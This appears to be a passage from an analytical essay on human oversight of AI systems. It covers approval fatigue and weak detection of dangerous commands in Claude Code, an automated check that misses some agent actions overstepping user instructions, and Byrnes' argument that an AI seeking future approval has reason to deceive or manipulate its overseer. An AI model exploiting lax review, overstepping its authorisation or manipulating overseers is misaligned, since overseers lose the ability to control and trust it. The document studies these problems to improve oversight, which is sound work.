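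A more certain benefit is that initial answers let designers measure how the assistant affects people's judgments. Krügel's participants could not say how much the advice had influenced them, and no individual's record would have shown it either. By comparing ratings from before and after, a hospital could find that its overseers approve 40% of closures alone and 60% after consulting the assistant, and could investigate why. The initial ratings take extra time. Suppose an overseer needs 12 minutes to rate a plan with the assistant's help, and 25 if she first rates it alone. Requiring a solo rating for every plan would roughly double the workload. Requiring it for a random fifth of plans would raise the average to 14.6 minutes, about 22% more, and the hospital could still detect a shift of that size within a few hundred plans.

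### Can models judge plans that nobody can check?

Everything said so far about advice depends on how good the adviser is. For verdicts without a checkable answer, the most relevant measurement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Many such proposals concern risks from AI systems that don't yet exist, so nobody can check a verdict by running the experiment.

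The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one pair's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. Agreement was 53% before discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The final test consists of 92 comparisons in which the scores also differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these is 77%.

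The rise in agreement from 53% to 68% depended on both discussion and people ending up sure of their verdicts. In a reply to readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers explained that agreement was around chance for strong preferences before discussion, and stayed around chance for moderate and weak preferences even afterward. Some of the disagreements that discussion resolved were real differences of opinion about a technique, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

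The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the comparisons. Almost every model scored within the range that guessing would produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at general agentic tasks. With only 92 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points, and if ten models all guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 58%. Fable 5 probably still has some skill, since it reached 69% on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions.

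Readers on LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair to the models because the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a colleague. One reader estimated that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had given a considered opinion. The researcher agreed that a fairer summary would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion, and added that each label had taken them less than an hour. Fable 5 did better with more computation, though other models did not.

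Another limit is that the test measures agreement with experts, so a model that correctly rejects a mistaken view they share will score badly. The comparisons also favour humans by design, because they include only proposals that some pair of researchers felt strongly about. But an overseer deciding whether to trust an assistant's verdict on a hard-to-check plan has little other evidence, and she has little reason to defer to a model that agrees with experts six times in ten.

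The same model could still be useful as a critic. Some of the experts' disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and a model can point to an overlooked paragraph even if it can't tell which research matters. Because the overseer can read that paragraph herself, critique is safer than advice in areas where models judge poorly, as long as she actually checks.

### Nine overseers and one assistant

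Help that improves each person's judgment can make a group's judgment worse. Suppose nine overseers vote on whether the savings in the ward plan are real, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. They then get an assistant that is right 80% of the time. On each question, each overseer is equally likely to copy the assistant or judge alone.

| Panel of nine | Each overseer is right | The majority is right |
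|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 90% |
| All use the same assistant | 75% | 83% |
| Each uses a different assistant | 75% | 95% |

When overseers on a panel share an AI assistant, each one becomes more accurate, but the panel as a whole becomes less accurate. This happens because about half of the panel makes the same mistake when the assistant is wrong, and the other members seldom outvote them. A hospital that tested its overseers one at a time would miss this decline and conclude that the assistant was helping.

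The last row is correct only if different assistants make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Cheung and colleagues tested models from three companies and found that they were all biased toward inaction, and most were also biased toward answering "no". Buying assistants from several developers would therefore recover only part of the difference between 83% and 95%. Leaving some members of the panel without an assistant is cheaper, and would at least keep its mistakes out of their votes.

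## How would a change in overseers' ratings affect an AI trained on them?

An AI trained on ratings usually changes its choices only if reflection shifts the ratings of some actions more than others. How often its choices change depends on the size of the shift, the random error in the ratings and the number of actions the AI compares.

### A rating in three parts

Suppose overseers rate actions from 0 to 100. A simple model splits each rating into

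rating = w + s_k + e,

where w is what the action is worth, s_k is the shift that reflection causes for actions of kind k, and e is random error, such as the effect of a misread line. The model assumes that an action has a definite worth, which some people would dispute for moral questions. They can instead take w to be the average rating that overseers give without extra reflection. The arithmetic stays the same, but it no longer tells us whether the shift is an improvement.

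Leaving random error aside, action A gets a higher rating than action B when

w_A − w_B > s_B − s_A.

If reflection changes the ratings of two actions equally, the same action still comes out ahead. A relative change can reverse their order if it is larger than the gap between them. For example, an AI that schedules staff might either lend an idle night nurse to a neighbouring hospital or keep her in reserve. Overseers rate lending her, the cooperative action, at 60 and keeping her, the self-serving one, at 58. If reflection lowers the rating for lending by one point relative to the other, lending is still rated higher, at 59 to 58. If reflection lowers it by three points, lending falls behind, at 57 to 58, and the AI keeps the nurse.

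Changing every rating by the same amount does matter in some designs. If the AI may act only on plans rated above 50, lowering every rating by three points will block plans that used to score 52. It also matters if the AI adds up its ratings over many steps. Raising every rating by one point gives a ten-step plan ten extra points and a four-step plan only four, so the AI will tend to favor longer plans. Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids this because it rewards each action on its own.

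Random error makes the effect of a shift less clear. If the error in individual ratings has a standard deviation of five points, a single rater will often prefer the worse action by accident. The table shows how often the cooperative action gets the higher rating.

| Relative shift against cooperation | One rater | Average of 25 raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| 1 point | 56% | 76% |
| 3 points | 44% | 24% |

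With one rater, even the three-point shift changes the outcome in only about one case in six, but with 25 raters it changes the outcome in about two in three. Training usually combines many ratings, so the AI can pick up a small shift that nobody would notice in one overseer's answers.

Most decisions are less close than this one. Suppose the gap in worth between the best cooperative action and the best self-serving one is normally distributed across decisions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten points. If the ratings have no random error, a relative shift of one point changes about 4% of choices, and a shift of three points changes about 12%. Even if reflection is simply mistaken, the average loss in worth per decision is only about 0.02 points for the smaller shift and 0.18 for the larger, because the AI changes its choice only where the two actions are nearly equal in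 worth.

That would be reassuring for a single hospital, but less so for an AI that schedules staff in a thousand hospitals and settles every close case in favour of the one it is scheduling for. Neighbouring hospitals might then stop helping one another altogether. The model leaves this out because it adds up decisions as if they did not affect each other.

### Why points in a game are not rating points

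An effect from the cooperation experiments, such as the three percentage points at the top of the plausible range, can't be used as the shift in this model, because it is a percentage of a player's money and can't be converted into marks on a rating scale. A player who gives three points less also keeps another 1.2 cents, whereas an overseer gains nothing by rating a plan three points lower.

Standardised effect sizes from these experiments may not apply to overseers' ratings. In the sacrificial dilemmas, thinking more raised acceptance of harm by 0.06 standard deviations on average. If overseers' ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the same effect would be 1.2 points, enough to reverse a one-point lead. This calculation assumes that reflection moves ratings of a staffing plan by the same fraction of a standard deviation as it moves verdicts on pushing a stranger off a bridge,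 and the experiments did not test that assumption. Their results can suggest which shifts to look for, but designers will have to measure the size of those shifts in actual ratings.

### What happens when an AI picks the top-rated plan

Random error causes more trouble when the AI can choose from many actions. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 50 points, and one person rates them with random errors that have a standard deviation of five points. The top-rated plan will score about 62.5 on average, or 12.5 points more than it is worth, because it is the plan with the largest error in its favor. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, from about 8 points with ten plans to 16 with a thousand.

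If four people rate each plan independently, the error in their average rating is half as large (5/√4 = 2.5 points), and the excess falls to about 6.3 points. When every plan is equally good, the error only makes the designer overestimate the chosen plan. When plans differ in quality, it also leads the AI to choose worse ones. The next table assumes that the true values of the 100 plans also have a standard deviation of five points.

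| Ratings of each plan | Rating of the top plan, above the average plan's worth | Its actual worth, above average |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| Four raters | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| No error | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Averaging ratings doesn't remove a shift that all the raters share, and it can give the shift more influence. If an AI chooses among 50 cooperative and 50 self-serving plans of equal worth, and reflection makes everyone rate the self-serving ones three points higher, a self-serving plan ranks first about 83% of the time with one rater. With four raters, this rises to about 97%, because averaging reduces the random error that can hide the shift. Searching more plans also increases the shift's effect. With one rater and only one plan of each kind, the self-serving plan would rank first 66% of the time.

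A hospital could pay one overseer to study a plan for an hour, or four overseers to study it for 15 minutes each. Averaging four independent ratings halves the random error, so the single hour reduces that error more only if the last 45 minutes cut it by more than half. Extra thinking would have to be very effective to do that, unless the important facts take more than 15 minutes to find. But if all four overseers stop reading at page 20 and the risks to patients are on page 30, they will all make the same mistake, and averaging their ratings won't remove it.

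### How closely do people look at what an AI wants to do?

Overseers in practice often have far less than 15 minutes. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Developers may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Spending a minute on each of 200 requests would take more than three hours.

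If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out how well people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

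The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own at risk. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The results also supported a product change Anthropic was announcing, in which the automated check would replace most requests. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch dangerous commands at several times that rate and still miss most of them.

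If a developer trained an AI on clicks like these, the main problem would be that good and bad actions get nearly the same rating, rather than a shift or ordinary random error. Late in a session, the testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97% of all commands. With ratings this close, almost any other advantage, such as finishing the job faster, could outweigh the danger. In the model, haste shrinks the differences in w. Restoring those differences would probably improve the AI's behaviour more than removing a shift of a point or two.

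The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people engage more when they face one substantial decision instead of a hundred trivial ones. This is not evidence that users are good at spotting harm, because many of the rejections must come from users changing their minds about what to build. If overseers have only so much attention to give, a designer might get better ratings by asking for fewer ratings.

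### Work that takes a person days

The actions that overseers have to judge are also getting longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The AI usually works several times faster than the expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

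A ten-minute review is 0.6% of a 27-hour task. The 27-hour horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the low end, about 12 hours, ten minutes would still be only 1.4% of the task. Three hours of review, roughly what Christiano had in mind for one decision, is 11% of 27 hours. If the trend continued for another year, horizons would grow about tenfold, and three hours would be about 1%.

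Reviewing work can take much less time than doing it. The success criteria for METR's main tasks are clear enough for a computer to check, so nobody has to spend 27 hours on the result. But while an overseer can check the ward plan's budget quickly, she may have to repeat much of the analysis to judge whether night patients will be safe. She also can't assume that the work is good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

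Designers could give the longest reviews to the plans with the most at stake and accept quick reviews of the rest. Alternatively, they could have overseers review a sample of plans slowly and train a model to predict their verdicts on the others.

### Can a few slow verdicts stand in for the rest?

The simplest way to predict an overseer's rating after reflection is to take their quick rating and add the average change that reflection causes for that kind of plan. The hospital can estimate this change by having its overseers rate a random sample of plans twice, once quickly and once after a long review. Suppose the change varies between plans with a standard deviation of ten points. With 50 cooperative and 50 self-serving plans, the hospital can estimate the relative shift between the two kinds to within about four points, which is too rough to distinguish a one-point shift from a three-point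 one. To estimate it to within one point, the hospital needs about 770 plans of each kind. At three hours per plan, the reviews would take about 4,600 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

This correction also works only on average. In Bago and colleagues' games, about one choice in six changed on reflection, in both directions, so adding the average change would have predicted hardly any of the individual changes. To predict individual verdicts, a model has to learn which features of a plan make an overseer reconsider. Current models do not seem especially good at this kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE*, the best model matched experts' considered preferences about research proposals only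 60% of the time.

Anthropic's automated check already works as a modest predictor, since it assesses whether the user has authorised an action. In the tests Anthropic described when it introduced the check, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who stopped to think would probably have seen the difference between the two.

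One feature of the check may be useful in other predictors. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the check's input so that they can't influence its decision. Similarly, a predictor for the ward plan would use the facts about beds, staff and patients to predict the overseer's verdict, without the AI's argument for closure. It would then miss anything sound in that argument, which matters when the case for a plan is hard to see from the facts alone.

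In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes explains why designers might accept an imperfect predictor of a person's judgment. An AI that seeks her future approval has a reason to deceive or manipulate her. If the AI instead consults her present judgment of each plan, "brainwash the overseer" scores badly because she objects to it now. In practice, the AI would consult a learned imitation of her.

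Byrnes sees a human parallel in pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, feels ashamed and usually drops the idea. Because Alex evaluates plans partly by imagining Hugh's reaction to them, he is less likely to fool the real Hugh.

The example depends on Alex's beliefs about Hugh, which could be wrong. A commenter on the essay asked what would correct imagined approval once it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the essay was not a plan for aligning AI and that he did not yet have one. The example also doesn't specify whether Alex imagines Hugh's first reaction or his considered opinion. People mostly see each other's first reactions, so an imitation learned from everyday behaviour would probably predict those.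 Occasional slow verdicts from the real overseer could correct some of the drift, at a cost similar to the one calculated above.

Drift is hardest to notice in the plans that matter most. Suppose the imitation's predictions are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of five points, and the AI uses them to compare a million plans for the same decision. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winning plan's predicted rating will exceed the overseer's real rating by about 24 points, because the AI will favor plans that look unusually good for reasons the imitation has misunderstood. Errors for similar plans are likely to be related, which would reduce this figure, but a learned model can also make occasional mistakes much larger than a bell curve would produce. Obviously harmful plans are less worrying, because even a crude imitation will predict that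 the overseer objects to harming patients for no reason.

A hospital could measure this by having overseers do long reviews of a random sample of plans and a sample of the AI's picks. If the predictions match the overseers' verdicts in the random sample but are too high among the AI's picks, the AI is exploiting errors in the imitation.

### An experiment with overseers

The games and dilemmas don't show how reflection would shift ratings of real AI plans. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning overseers to different kinds of review. They could ask participants for a full day's work, as METR did in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models and gave them eight working hours to speed up a program. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight.

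In a version for oversight, each participant would rate eight plans by an AI agent, drawn from a pool of 80. One group would have two minutes per plan, another an hour, and the third an hour with an AI assistant. Giving the last two groups the same time separates the AI assistant's effect from that of a longer review. Every plan would go to people in all three groups, in random order.

Half of the plans would be cooperative and half self-serving, so that researchers could estimate the relative shift. For half of each kind, the researchers would know whether the figures were sound, because they had either confirmed that they were or planted a fault, such as savings counted twice. The gap between a group's ratings of sound and faulty plans would measure its accuracy. The assistant would sometimes give wrong advice about these plans, to test whether people checked its advice or copied it.

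The number of participants needed depends on how much individuals differ. Suppose the gap between a participant's average ratings of the two kinds of plan has a standard deviation of ten points across participants. Using the formula applied earlier to the cooperation experiments, each group would need about 174 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point relative shift between two groups. Three groups would require about 520 people and 2,800 hours of reviewing. Detecting a one-point shift would take nine times as many people. The smaller experiment could therefore detect the shift that made the AI keep the nurse, but would probably miss one too small to change that choice.

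The researchers could then train three copies of the same AI, one on each group's ratings, and let them choose among new plans. If the copies nearly always chose alike, designers could ignore differences in the average ratings. If they differed, their choices would show which kinds of plan had gained or lost favor through reflection. For a fair comparison, each copy should learn from the same number of ratings, though a hospital with a fixed budget could collect about 30 two-minute ratings for every one-hour rating. A fourth copy, trained on those extra quick ratings, would show whether the longer reviews were worth the money.

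Some people in the hour-long groups would stop thinking after ten minutes. The researchers should still include them in the main analysis, because real overseers will do the same. They should also record which pages everyone opens. They could give a random half of each group a version of every plan with the important facts on page 1. If the quick and slow groups agreed when reading this version, the extra time would mainly have helped people find the facts.

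The plans with known answers cannot settle the moral questions, because people can become better at checking figures without becoming better at weighing one hospital's interests against another's. If an hour's thought made overseers better at finding false savings and also harsher on self-serving plans, the first change would not show that the second was an improvement. Designers would learn from the experiment how much their AI's behaviour depends on the choice between quick and slow verdicts, but they would still have to decide which verdicts it should follow.
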